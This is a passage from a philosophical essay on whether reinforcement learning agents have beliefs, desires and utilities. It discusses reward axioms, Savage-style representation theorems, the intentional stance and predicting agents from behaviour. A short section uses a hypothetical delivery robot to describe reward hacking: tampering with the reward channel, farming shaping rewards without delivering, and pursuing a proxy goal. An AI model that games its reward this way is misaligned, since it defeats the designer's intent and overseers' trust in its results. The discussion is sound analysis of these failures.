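The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The difference in value between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), or stay the same, and the factor may depend on the step but not on A or B. With all five axioms in place, there is a utility function u such that

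u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and history h. This is the return from the first section, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The converse also holds, so any goal that breaks one of the axioms has no such reward function.

An agent that values its total winnings at their square root satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. At the start, the difference between winning nothing and winning £1 is worth 1 to it, and so is the difference between winning £1 and winning £4. After it has won £1, the first difference is worth √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the second is worth √5 − √2, or about 0.82. The fifth axiom fails because the earlier win scales the two differences by different factors. To represent these preferences with rewards, the designer would have to include the running total in the state, so that the reward for each step could depend on it.

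This still allows some kinds of caution about money. Suppose the utility of winning W pounds is 1 − (½)^W. A guaranteed £1 is then worth 0.5, and an even chance of £2 or nothing is worth only 0.375. These preferences satisfy all five axioms, with a reward of ½ and a discount of ½ for each £1 win. The discount here reflects how extra money matters less to an agent that already has some, rather than impatience.

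Psychologists have found that people's choices violate such axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it well. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also limits what the theorem shows about a table learner, because a designer with coherent preferences can write down a suitable reward for a learner that may have no preferences of its own.

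### One discount rate for everything

Engineers usually apply the same γ to every step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of preferences that look reasonable but that no fixed γ can fit. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that involve jumping down.

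With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the four jumping routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one. The same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, staying on a path forever must reduce value by exactly ten times as much as staying for one extra step before taking the best route. Preferences about short delays therefore determine preferences about staying forever, but the idea of rational choice does not seem to require this.

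Pitis derives a more flexible rule from seven axioms. Four are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three require the agent to be indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that never arise, to rank plans the same way before and after taking an action, and to give the distant future less and less weight. The resulting discount factor can depend on the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 at some steps. Earlier economists ruled out values above 1 because repeating such a step forever could make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that some steps, such as a particular pawn move in chess, can't be repeated forever.

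Bowling and colleagues keep every discount between 0 and 1, but both results show that a fixed γ is an extra assumption about what is worth wanting. The assumption does less harm if the agent finds the best policy, because Pitis proves that for any fixed γ, some reward function gives that policy its correct value. A utility function is supposed to rank all the options, however, and this reward function may still rank the inferior policies wrongly. Most real learners end up with an inferior policy.

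### Keeping to the same side

Some simple goals cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Suppose the delivery robot passes through two corridors in turn and keeps to the left or right in each. The staff don't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side in both. So "left, left" and "right, right" are acceptable, and the other two policies are not.

Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The returns are:

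- left, left: L₁ + γL₂
- right, right: R₁ + γR₂
- left, right: L₁ + γR₂
- right, left: R₁ + γL₂

The first two returns add up to L₁ + R₁ + γ(L₂ + R₂), and so do the last two. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of M each, the returns of the unacceptable ones also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M, and all four policies are optimal. Even without making both acceptable policies optimal, the designer can't make each of them better than both unacceptable ones, because their returns would then have a larger total.

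Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove the result for the task of choosing a different action in each of two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into the task of choosing the same action in both. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. This was more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

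Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, which allows a first step to shrink the difference between two continuations but not to reverse it. In this example, the better side in the second corridor is whichever side the robot kept to in the first, so changing the first step reverses which continuation is better. If the robot's state includes the side it used in the first corridor, the designer can reward it for using the same side again. The preferences a reward can express therefore depend on how the designer describes the state.

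Another remedy is to keep more than one score. In the robot's case, with no discounting, one score could give +1 for going left in the first corridor and −1 for going left in the second, and the other score could do the reverse. Only the two acceptable policies then keep both totals from being negative. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several scores can capture any set of deterministic policies, which are policies with no random choice. But an agent that has to meet several minimum scores is no longer maximising one expected utility, and Bowling and colleagues point out that its goal will violate at least one of the axioms.

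Abel and colleagues' paper also shows that a single reward function may be unable to express a task across several environments, even if each environment taken separately has a reward function that works. The designer may therefore need to know which environment the agent will face before choosing the reward. In decision theory, new information about the world changes the probabilities but not the utilities. A reward that has to change with the environment encodes some of the designer's beliefs, which makes it harder to treat as utility.

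### Goods that don't share a scale

One might accept the mathematics and still doubt that good goals satisfy the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan count the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that the field should handle more carefully. They doubt completeness in particular, because some things may not be comparable. For example, it is unclear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

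Calling the breakfast and the walk equally good doesn't solve the problem. If they were exactly equal, adding a biscuit to the breakfast should make it better than the walk, but for many people the biscuit wouldn't settle the choice. A designer writing a reward function must still give each option a number, so the reward contains an exact trade-off that was never part of the designer's goal.

Their other example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais used against the independence axiom. In the first, you can take £1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can take an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people prefer the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. But the second choice is the first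 with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of £1 million too.

If making both choices is merely a mistake, Bowling and colleagues' distinction between goals and behaviour deals with it. But some people stand by both choices after thinking about them because they care about certainty itself, and it is hard to see why that isn't part of their goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* advises learning what the axioms exclude and remaining open to other ways of specifying goals, though it doesn't recommend giving up rewards. That seems right, and it means reward is at best one way of expressing some of the things an agent could want.

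### Reward as the source of desire

Even a goal that satisfies every axiom may be only the designer's goal and not the agent's. Whether a reinforcement learning agent has desires of its own depends on what a desire is. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) mentions theories that identify desires with dispositions to act, with pleasure and with learning. Timothy Schroeder defends a learning theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004).

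The three faces are that desires move us to act, that satisfying them pleases us, and that they make certain things count as rewards. Schroeder argues that only the last is essential to desire. Roughly, you desire something for its own sake if representing it as the case helps drive your reward-based learning, which in human brains involves the dopamine system. This allows for desires that can't lead to action, such as wanting your team to have won last night's match.

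This theory suits reinforcement learning well, and it connects desire with the reward rather than with the learned values. In the earlier coffee example, you desire the coffee for its own sake, while grinding the beans has only a learned value as a means to it. But Schroeder's account requires the agent to represent what it desires. If a docking sensor on the robot produces its reward signal, the robot might meet this condition in a minimal way. If an engineer's program monitors the corridor and sends the robot a reward of 10, nothing in the robot represents the dock as what the reward is for, even though the update rule and the rewards could be the same in both cases.

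The theory also has an awkward consequence for trained systems. Engineers often switch off learning after training, and reward signals then no longer change the system. On Schroeder's account, a robot that desired to reach the dock would seem to lose that desire when learning was switched off, even though it would keep driving to the dock exactly as before. A defender could say that the robot now acts from habit. Someone who thinks desires are dispositions to act will find it more natural to say that the robot's desires have not changed.

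### Whether simple agents need preferences

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that simple agents may not need anything like desire, an argument that Spurrett sets out in detail. He starts with a cockroach that runs away when hairs on its head register a gust of air. One cue triggers one response, and this works as long as the cue is reliable. Where cues are ambiguous or other animals produce false ones, evolution can favour states that combine several cues and can guide many different actions. Sterelny counts these states as belief-like.

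Sterelny thinks there was much less pressure to evolve desire-like states, which he takes to represent goals and allow planning. The parts of an animal's body share the same evolutionary interests, so selection should not favor deceptive signals between them, and signals such as thirst should be reliable. An animal can then manage with a set of drives and a fixed order of priority among them. It gains little from having preferences about drinks if thirst already makes it drink.

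Spurrett disputes both steps. Signals inside the body can be ambiguous without any deception. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors for sugar, for example, and the body has to estimate temperature from several types of receptor spread unevenly over the skin. Even with perfect signals, an animal would still have to choose what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle or move somewhere warmer, and these options differ in how much energy and time they take and how much they expose the animal to predators.

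On Spurrett's view, the animal needs a way to compare actions by their likely results. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, uses "preferences" for internal states that represent the expected value of actions or situations. These require less than desires do, since they need not be conscious, represent a goal or figure in anyone's reasons. Spurrett accepts that fixed rankings sometimes suffice. Sea slugs, for example, eat almost any animal matter, including eggs, but while laying their own eggs they release a hormone that stops them eating. However, a fixed ranking doesn't allow trade-offs, so an animal that always put thirst above hunger would give up a large meal for a drop of water.

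There is some direct evidence for such states. In experiments on eye movements, neuroscientists found that before an animal moved its eyes, the activity of neurons associated with each possible movement varied with the reward the animal could expect from that movement. The dispute is also partly about terminology. Spurrett grants that if Sterelny's drives represent how strongly the animal is motivated, they function much like preferences.

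The dispute matters here because Spurrett later argues, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, that model-free reinforcement learning is "a kind of existence proof" that preferences can be useful without beliefs. A Q-learner's table, for instance, ranks the learner's actions. If such a ranking is enough for preferences, desire-like states could have evolved before belief-like ones.

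Spurrett cautions that many model-free systems are given much of their information. A chess program, for example, receives the exact position and never has to tell a bishop from a pawn. One could also object that any learner must register its current state, and that this is already a simple belief. Spurrett answers that a belief-like state must be usable when its cue is absent, and registering the current state doesn't meet that standard. The standard is reasonable, since without it the cockroach would have beliefs about gusts of air.

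The claim that what remains is desire-like is the weaker part of the argument. Spurrett's preferences represent *expected* value, which already depends on how likely the results are. As the risky lever example showed, a Q-learner has an estimate of EU(a) without having P or U. That estimate is enough to rank actions, and Spurrett's existence proof establishes that such a ranking can be useful without a world model. But the proof doesn't establish that the agent has a utility function, or a desire that would stay the same if its information changed.

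### Training on reward and aiming at reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, in a passage that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes, describes a reinforcement learning agent as always trying to increase its reward. This is broadly accurate as a description of training. It doesn't follow that the trained agent aims at reward, because reward can shape a policy without becoming its goal.

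Suppose the dock stands under a green lamp throughout the delivery robot's training. A policy of driving to the dock and a policy of driving to the lamp earn the same reward, so reward can't be used to select between them. If the engineer later moves the lamp to an empty corridor, the robot may follow it and leave the parcel there. A third policy might do whatever makes the number in the reward channel large, including tampering with the channel. It too could have earned the same reward in training if the robot never had a chance to tamper.

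The reward may not even match what the designer wants. Abel and colleagues note that rewards both define the task and leave a trail of "bread crumbs" that makes it easier to learn. An engineer might give the robot a small reward each time it gets closer to the dock, without valuing those approaches for their own sake. The robot might then increase its total reward by repeatedly backing away and approaching again, while delivering nothing.

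How closely an agent is tied to reward depends on its design. If a Q-learner stumbled on a way to tamper with the reward channel while still learning, its entry for that action would rise and it would probably tamper again. But its entries are only for actions, and it can't predict that tampering would increase its reward until it has tried it. A policy-based agent may lack even those entries. A model-based agent like R-Max most clearly aims at reward, because it chooses its actions by the total reward it predicts. For other designs, we can't tell from the reward function alone what the trained agent is trying to achieve, if anything.

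## Reading beliefs and goals into a policy

Someone who does not know a delivery robot's reward function or what is stored inside it could still learn its policy by watching it in enough situations. On the behaviouristic reading, the policy should be enough to assign the robot probabilities and utilities, since these only summarise its choices. Savage's representation theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, but it requires far more preferences than a policy reveals.

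### What Savage's theorem starts from

In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome, which is a result the agent cares about, to every state. For example, taking the short corridor is the act that gets the robot to the dock if the floor is sound and leaves it stuck if it isn't.

Savage's theorem starts from an agent's ranking of acts. If the ranking obeys Savage's axioms, there are a probability function over states and a utility function such that the agent ranks one act above another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

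The method separates probability from utility by attaching the same prize to different events. Suppose an agent would rather win a prize if the floor is sound than enter a lottery for it with 84 winning tickets out of 100, but would choose the lottery if it had 86. The prize is the same in each case, so the agent's probability that the floor is sound must be about 0.85. Once the observer has the probabilities, she can use gambles to measure how much the agent values different prizes.

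This requires an enormous ranking of acts. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, explains that the ranking must include every possible function from states to outcomes, so ten states and ten outcomes already give ten billion acts. Many are bizarre, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and to peace if it doesn't. Richard Jeffrey objected that to take such an act seriously, you would have to change your views about the causes of war and weather so radically that your preference would be meaningless. The robot at the junction, by contrast, chooses between two acts, both of which it can perform.

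### Accepting and rejecting contracts

Reinforcement learning looks like an easier case, because the rewards are already numbers and only the probabilities are missing. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem for this situation. They consider contracts, which list the reward for each possible event. The contract (1, −5), for example, could pay 1 if the robot gets through the short corridor and cost 5 if it gets stuck. A decision maker is rational in their sense if:

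- it finds every possible contract acceptable, rejectable or both;
- it finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract, with gains and losses swapped, rejectable;
- whenever it finds two contracts acceptable, it also accepts any sum of positive multiples of them;
- it accepts any contract that cannot lose, and never accepts one that is certain to lose.

It follows that there is a unique set of probabilities such that the decision maker accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. Sunehag and Hutter represent contracts as points in a space. The axioms imply that the boundary between accepted and rejected contracts is flat, and its slope gives the probabilities. For example, with two events, the robot might be offered a contract in which it gains 1 if it gets through and loses x if it gets stuck. If it accepts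 when x is below about 5.67 and rejects when x is higher, it treats getting through as 5.67 times as likely as getting stuck, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85 for getting through.

The axiom about sums and multiples would be unreasonable if rewards were amounts of money. You might risk £10 on a good bet but refuse the same bet at ten thousand times the stakes. The axiom makes sense only if the rewards already measure how much the results matter, so the theorem relies on treating reward as utility.

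Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to actions that affect what happens next, where each action has its own probabilities, and to sequences of decisions, where the agent in effect chooses a whole policy at once. They conclude that a complete rational decision maker implicitly has a probabilistic model of its environment. The decision maker could be a person, a dog or a set of rules, and it might have no probabilities written down.

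The decision maker must judge every contract, but Sunehag and Hutter point out that a specialist with a single task may not need implicit probabilities. For example, if two companies sell equally good pizzas at the same price, you can choose between them just by thinking that one is more likely to deliver on time.

The delivery robot is a specialist of this kind. It chooses the short way, which yields 10 if it gets through and nothing otherwise, over the long way, which yields 8.1. If we assume that it maximises expected return, this choice shows only that its probability of getting through is at least 0.81.

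An engineer could retrain the robot under thousands of different contracts and record which corridor it ended up taking each time. If the training went well, the results would point to a probability of 0.85. But every run would produce a different table of action values, and each resulting robot would have a policy for only one contract. The 0.85 would describe the whole collection of robots, or the process that produced them, and no single robot. (Some agents can pursue many goals without retraining, and a later section discusses how researchers recover the environment's dynamics from their policies.)

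A complete policy includes responses to situations that never arise, but it gives only the chosen action in each one. It doesn't show which action came second, how close the choice was, or what the agent would have done with different options or rewards.

### An imagined environment for every policy

A policy may not determine beliefs and goals, but it could still rule some out. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work out which beliefs and goals are consistent with a given policy. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining and predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. McGregor and colleagues treat the stance as an optional perspective and leave open whether a "true" agent would need something more.

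They begin by describing the system from the outside. At each step it receives one of a finite number of sensor values and produces one of a finite number of actions, possibly at random. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, meaning how likely each action is after any sequence of sensor values and actions.

The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions and sends back sensor values. At each step, this environment also produces a success or no-success signal that the system can't see. McGregor and colleagues call the combination a teleo-environment. The system's supposed goal is to maximize the chance of at least one success.

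Finally, the observer checks whether any other policy would have a better chance of success in the imagined environment. If none would, she may attribute to the system the belief that it is in an environment like this one and the goal of succeeding there. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one. This method is much more permissive than inverse reinforcement learning, the standard engineering method for inferring goals, which usually assumes the environment is known and infers only the reward.

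A thermostat switches the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm. An observer could imagine it in a world where "cold" and "warm" readings come up at random, without imagining a room or a comfortable temperature. In this world, each usual response has a 50% chance of success, but a single different response makes later success impossible. The thermostat's policy is certain to succeed eventually. A policy that first responds differently on the third reading has only two chances, so it fails a quarter of the time. The thermostat's policy is therefore the only optimal one.

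The same trick works for any deterministic policy. By McGregor and colleagues' theorem, a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. Even a stone that never moves is acting optimally if we attribute to it the belief that the slightest movement would be disastrous. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

If being an agent means behaving optimally for some combination of beliefs and goals, every deterministic system counts as an agent. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Under this definition, agents have no special way of behaving that lets us recognise them from outside.

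A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because if two actions are equally good, always taking one of them would work just as well. It can still be trivially optimal, because when success is equally likely whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including tossing a coin.

The ε-greedy learner at the two levers pulls its higher-ranked lever in 95% of rounds. For its policy to be optimal, the imagined environment has to make both levers equally good in every round. The observer therefore can't attribute to the learner a preference for the higher-ranked lever, even though pulling that lever so often is the most obvious fact about its behaviour.

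### Updating the attributed beliefs

Beliefs are supposed to change with evidence, so the observer needs a way to update the beliefs she attributes to the system. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, the rest of the policy remains optimal for an updated version of that environment after each new observation and action. The update, which they call value-laden filtering, applies Bayes' rule to what the system observed. It also assumes that success has not happened yet, even though the system can't tell whether it has.

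In one example, a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step and entering environment X. If it fails, it enters environment Y. It can't tell X and Y apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Only the first success counts, so the system should choose B. Value-laden filtering therefore attributes to the system certainty that it is in Y, although it has a 90% chance of being in X.

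The observer can avoid this strange belief by changing the imagined environment so that success can happen only once. Ordinary Bayesian updating then gives the system a credence of 0.9 that it is in X, where its actions no longer matter. So the same behaviour at the same moment fits a credence in X of either 0 or 0.9, depending entirely on how the observer describes the goal.

Updating can fail altogether if the agent has limited memory. The standard example is the absent-minded driver. In a simple version, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. She leaves too early if she always exits, and misses both if she never does. Her best policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which gives her a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of taking the right one. A random policy is uniquely optimal here because the comparison includes only policies that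 need no memory.

Now suppose she drives past the first exit. In the updated environment only the correct exit remains, so the best policy is to always take it. But she can't remember passing the first exit, so she still tosses a coin. Her policy, which was optimal for the original environment, isn't optimal for the updated one. McGregor and colleagues conclude that no attribution to this driver can update by value-laden filtering. Many reinforcement learning agents, such as a robot in a maze that responds only to its current view, have similar limits.

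McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to tell which of the permissible attributions is better, though they suspect that a better account of cognitive limits would help. Dennett thought that the intentional stance was much more productive for some systems than for others, and attributing a fear of moving to the stone is presumably not productive at all. The framework also can't distinguish a belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from a belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because the two are true in the same circumstances.

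### One product, many pairs

Ambiguity arises even without such far-fetched environments. Suppose an agent finds a gamble as good as a guaranteed utility of 1, and losing the gamble has a utility of 0. The agent could give a probability of 0.5 to winning a prize with a utility of 2, or 0.25 to winning one with a utility of 4.

| Probability of winning | Utility of the prize | Value of the gamble | Value of the same prize on a fair coin toss |
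|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows how Savage's method would distinguish the two pairs. An agent with the first pair would be indifferent between the gamble and the coin toss, while an agent with the second would prefer the coin toss. But this test requires the agent to face that choice. If its environment contains no such coin, its policy won't include a response to one.

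The method also assumes that a prize is worth the same whichever event it depends on. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems make this assumption, and that it is arguably false of people. For example, an umbrella won by betting on rain is worth more than one won by betting on sunshine. If a prize's utility can vary like this, we can no longer use the coin toss to tell which pair is right.

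Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that the problem is general. They imagine an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla and tries to deduce what she believes and desires. David Lewis and Donald Davidson thought decision theory could make this deduction possible. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that every existing theorem has at least one of three defects.

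Lewis and Davidson relied on Jeffrey's decision theory, which requires relatively little of Karla's preferences. But these preferences underdetermine her beliefs, because they fix only the products of probability and utility. One probability function might give 0.6 to one sentence and 0.4 to another, while a second function reverses the numbers and fits her preferences equally well. The interpreter then can't tell which sentence Karla thinks is more likely.

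Savage's stronger requirements remove the ambiguity, but no real person comes close to meeting them. Karla would need preferences about acts that produce the same result whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it implausible that anyone must have such preferences to have beliefs at all.

Other theorists add information that the interpreter can't get from Karla's choices. Richard Bradley, for example, adds preferences between conditionals. Karla might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine to learning that if there is beef there will be beer. The interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals would reveal which conditional she prefers.

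This argument assumes there is a fact about what Karla believes. A behaviourist could deny that and use whichever pair of numbers is more convenient. An engineer may be able to settle what a machine believes by looking at what it stores, but she is then relying on more than its policy.

### Whether the numbers describe anything real

Mentalists and behaviourists disagree partly about what to do when the same choices fit several descriptions. Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and accuse behaviourists of confusing the evidence for a theory with its subject matter. Archaeologists study pots and pans, but their theories are about how ancient people lived. Economists could likewise use only evidence about choices and still have theories about the mental states that cause those choices.

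Dietrich and List mainly argue that we should accept that states playing the roles of belief and preference are real, because our best theories of economic choice refer to them. Scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that the things their best theories refer to are real, as physicists do with electrons. These states don't have to be conscious. A belief represents what the world is like from the agent's perspective, and a preference motivates action.

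Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is no longer available, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples explains both choices. The guest might be following a rule of politeness or hoping for the host's approval. Both explanations fit these choices, but they could lead to different predictions in other situations, for example if the host would never find out. Dietrich and List conclude that there can be a fact about which explanation is right, even if the choices so far don't reveal it.

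Their argument leads to different conclusions about different machines. The best explanation of R-Max's choices refers to one table that predicts states and another that predicts rewards, and these come close to playing the roles of belief and desire. The best explanation of a Q-learner's choices refers to action values and an update rule, not to the utility function with diminishing returns that an economist might fit to those choices.

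In the lever example, the economist's explanation gave worse predictions than the update rule. This is a problem even if, as a mentalist might object, the update rule is only a lower-level explanation, like an account of brain cells. So although Dietrich and List reject the idea that economists should replace preferences with brain processes, their case for real preferences in people doesn't extend to every system whose choices fit a utility function.

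In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) argues for the behavioural interpretation even for people. Someone who usually chooses coffee over tea might not do so if she is running late, has an important meeting, or would be taking the last of her flatmate's coffee. To represent her choices as consistent, a decision theorist has to assign her preferences over situations described in all this detail. People ordinarily explain her choice just by saying that she likes the taste of coffee. Thoma doubts that the coffee drinker forms any attitude to the whole detailed situation before she pours a cup.

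Thoma argues that learning or evolution can make a person's choices consistent even if she doesn't weigh up all the details of each one. For example, a habit of drinking coffee can switch off on the day of an important meeting. Agents are also under pressure to choose consistently, because others can exploit them if they don't. If we don't require preferences to be mental states, decision theory can cover unreflective human choices as well as those of rats and pigeons. By the same reasoning, it can cover a Q-learner that has finished training, as long as its choices are consistent.

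Thoma's one concession to mentalism is that the theorist must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes or perceives. A robot that goes left at a junction on Monday and right on Tuesday may have faced two different choices, rather than chosen inconsistently, if its camera registers a lamp that somebody moved overnight. So even a behaviourist needs to know something about what the robot's sensors pick up.

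But if every difference the robot registers can make an option count as a new one, no two of its choices can ever conflict, and it is as trivially consistent as the stone. The behaviourist has to decide which differences matter, and can't do so from the choices alone. I think this problem is more serious for a single policy than for a person, because we can usually ask a person which differences matter to them.

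Meacham and Weisberg object to reading any theorem of this kind as a description of an agent's mind. They point out that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is maximising expected utility when a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He still acts to keep Irene Adler safe, though he now wants to put her in danger. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, but they no longer describe his mind.

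A behaviourist will say that this story is impossible, because Holmes's beliefs and desires consist entirely of his preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption the theorem doesn't prove. The assumption also fits badly with how people behave. Many shoppers would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer, and it is hard to explain both choices as maximising expected utility.

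An engineer could build a less dramatic version of Holmes's case by recording in a list what R-Max does in every situation. A machine that follows the list makes the same choices as R-Max, so a theorem based only on choices must assign both the same probabilities and utilities. But the list contains no prediction of what any action will lead to. If the engineer changed a reward, R-Max could recalculate, while the list would stay the same.

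### Describing an agent and advising it

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, proposes that the mentalistic reading is preferable for describing how agents choose, but that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable for saying how they should choose. This view has some appeal, because an explanation of a choice ought to mention what caused it, whereas advice to be consistent can apply to agents with very different minds.

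Meacham and Weisberg raise a difficulty for the second half of the proposal. If an agent's utilities are by definition whatever its choices maximise, any agent that has utilities is already maximising them, so telling it to maximise expected utility is pointless. Advising it instead to have preferences that obey the axioms doesn't determine which option it should take, because every option has the highest expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

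Suppose an engineer's robot takes the long corridor when the short one is worth more. If she inferred the robot's utilities from its behaviour, she might never discover the mistake, because always going the long way is uniquely optimal in some imagined environment. To detect it, she has to compare the robot's choice with a reward and probabilities that aren't inferred from that choice, as the thin reading allows.

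### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Outside information can also make attributed beliefs more useful for prediction. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximises expected utility according to a world model, which is only a mathematical representation of whatever produces the agent's choices. They also assume that an observer knows the utility and the results of each decision in the training environment, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happens in training. They then calculate what the observer can deduce about the agent's choices in an environment she hasn't seen.

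The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the patients' health, and 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. For each group, the table gives the percentage of all patients who are in that group and do well.

| Blood pressure | Do well with A | Do well with B |
|---|---|---|
| At this level (40% of patients) | 20% | 40% |
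| At another level (60% of patients) | 20% | 20% |

Overall, 60% of patients do well with B and 40% with A. Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to the level in the first row. Nothing changes for the 40% who were already at that level. But the AI has never seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at this new level, so its world model could predict any response from them. It might expect anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients to do well with A, and anywhere from 40% to 100% with B. The AI could therefore judge B to be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better.

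Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the training data perfectly. With the second drug, one predicts success rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, while the other predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so she can't predict its choice.

In this kind of case she can rule out A only if B's lead among the familiar patients, in percentage points, is larger than the percentage of patients who are unfamiliar. Here the lead is 20 points and 60% of patients are unfamiliar, so she can't. If far more patients had started at the right blood pressure, a smaller lead would have been enough. Observing an agent grounded in several environments can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something will change without learning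 how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

The predictions get weaker if the assumptions are only roughly true. If the AI's beliefs can differ slightly from the real probabilities, B could be as much as 55 points behind A in the example, rather than 40. The AI might also have learned a goal that only resembles the patients' health. If there is at least a 90% chance that an outcome meets the AI's goal whenever the patient does well, B could be as much as 64 points worse than A by the AI's standard. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, she can't use the training data to predict what the AI will choose.

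Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even under the original assumptions. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that a patient would have done equally well if he had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. They prove that the AI's behaviour can never show that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense. We can infer more about whether it believes a decision harms someone, because the training data limit what it can believe about that.

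These results apply to an agent that takes the second drug into account when it chooses. A Q-learner with one entry for each treatment would store about 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and nothing about blood pressure. Once it stopped exploring, it would keep prescribing B after the second drug arrived, until enough bad results brought B's entry below 0.4. Anyone who knew how it worked could predict this with confidence, whereas an observer who assumed it had a world model would have to allow for either treatment.

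## Rats, slime moulds and the claim that belief needs language

When several sets of beliefs and desires fit someone's behaviour, we can usually ask her which is right. Nobody can ask a Q-learner, and nobody can ask a rat. Donald Davidson, one of the philosophers who hoped to use decision theory to work out what people think, held that in the rat's case there is nothing to ask about. He argued that only creatures with language have beliefs, desires or any other propositional attitudes. If he was right, then on the mentalistic reading decision theory is false of every learner that lacks language, and it makes no difference what the learner stores. (Systems that do produce language come up in a later section.)

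Rats are a good test of the claim that belief needs language. Psychologists have developed experiments to determine whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or because it expects food and wants it, and the same experiments would distinguish a Q-learner from R-Max.

### From belief to language

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs the argument from two of Davidson's essays:

- a creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs;
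- a creature with beliefs has the concept of belief;
- a creature with the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature with propositional attitudes has language. The first premise is fairly plausible, since it is hard to see how a mouse could want to avoid the cat without believing anything about cats.

Davidson's second premise is that to believe something, you have to understand that you could be wrong, which means grasping the difference between how things are and how you take them to be. He illustrated this with surprise. Suppose you go to the fridge for milk and there isn't any. On his account, you are surprised because you realise that what you believed was false, and you couldn't realise this without some idea of what a belief is. A creature that merely stopped going to the fridge would have changed its behaviour without recognising a mistake.

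Davidson supported the third premise with what he called triangulation. Two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses. When their responses differ, each can come to distinguish the object from their own view of it. Davidson held that people can share a world in this way, and know they share it, only by talking to each other. A creature that never communicated would have nothing to check its view against.

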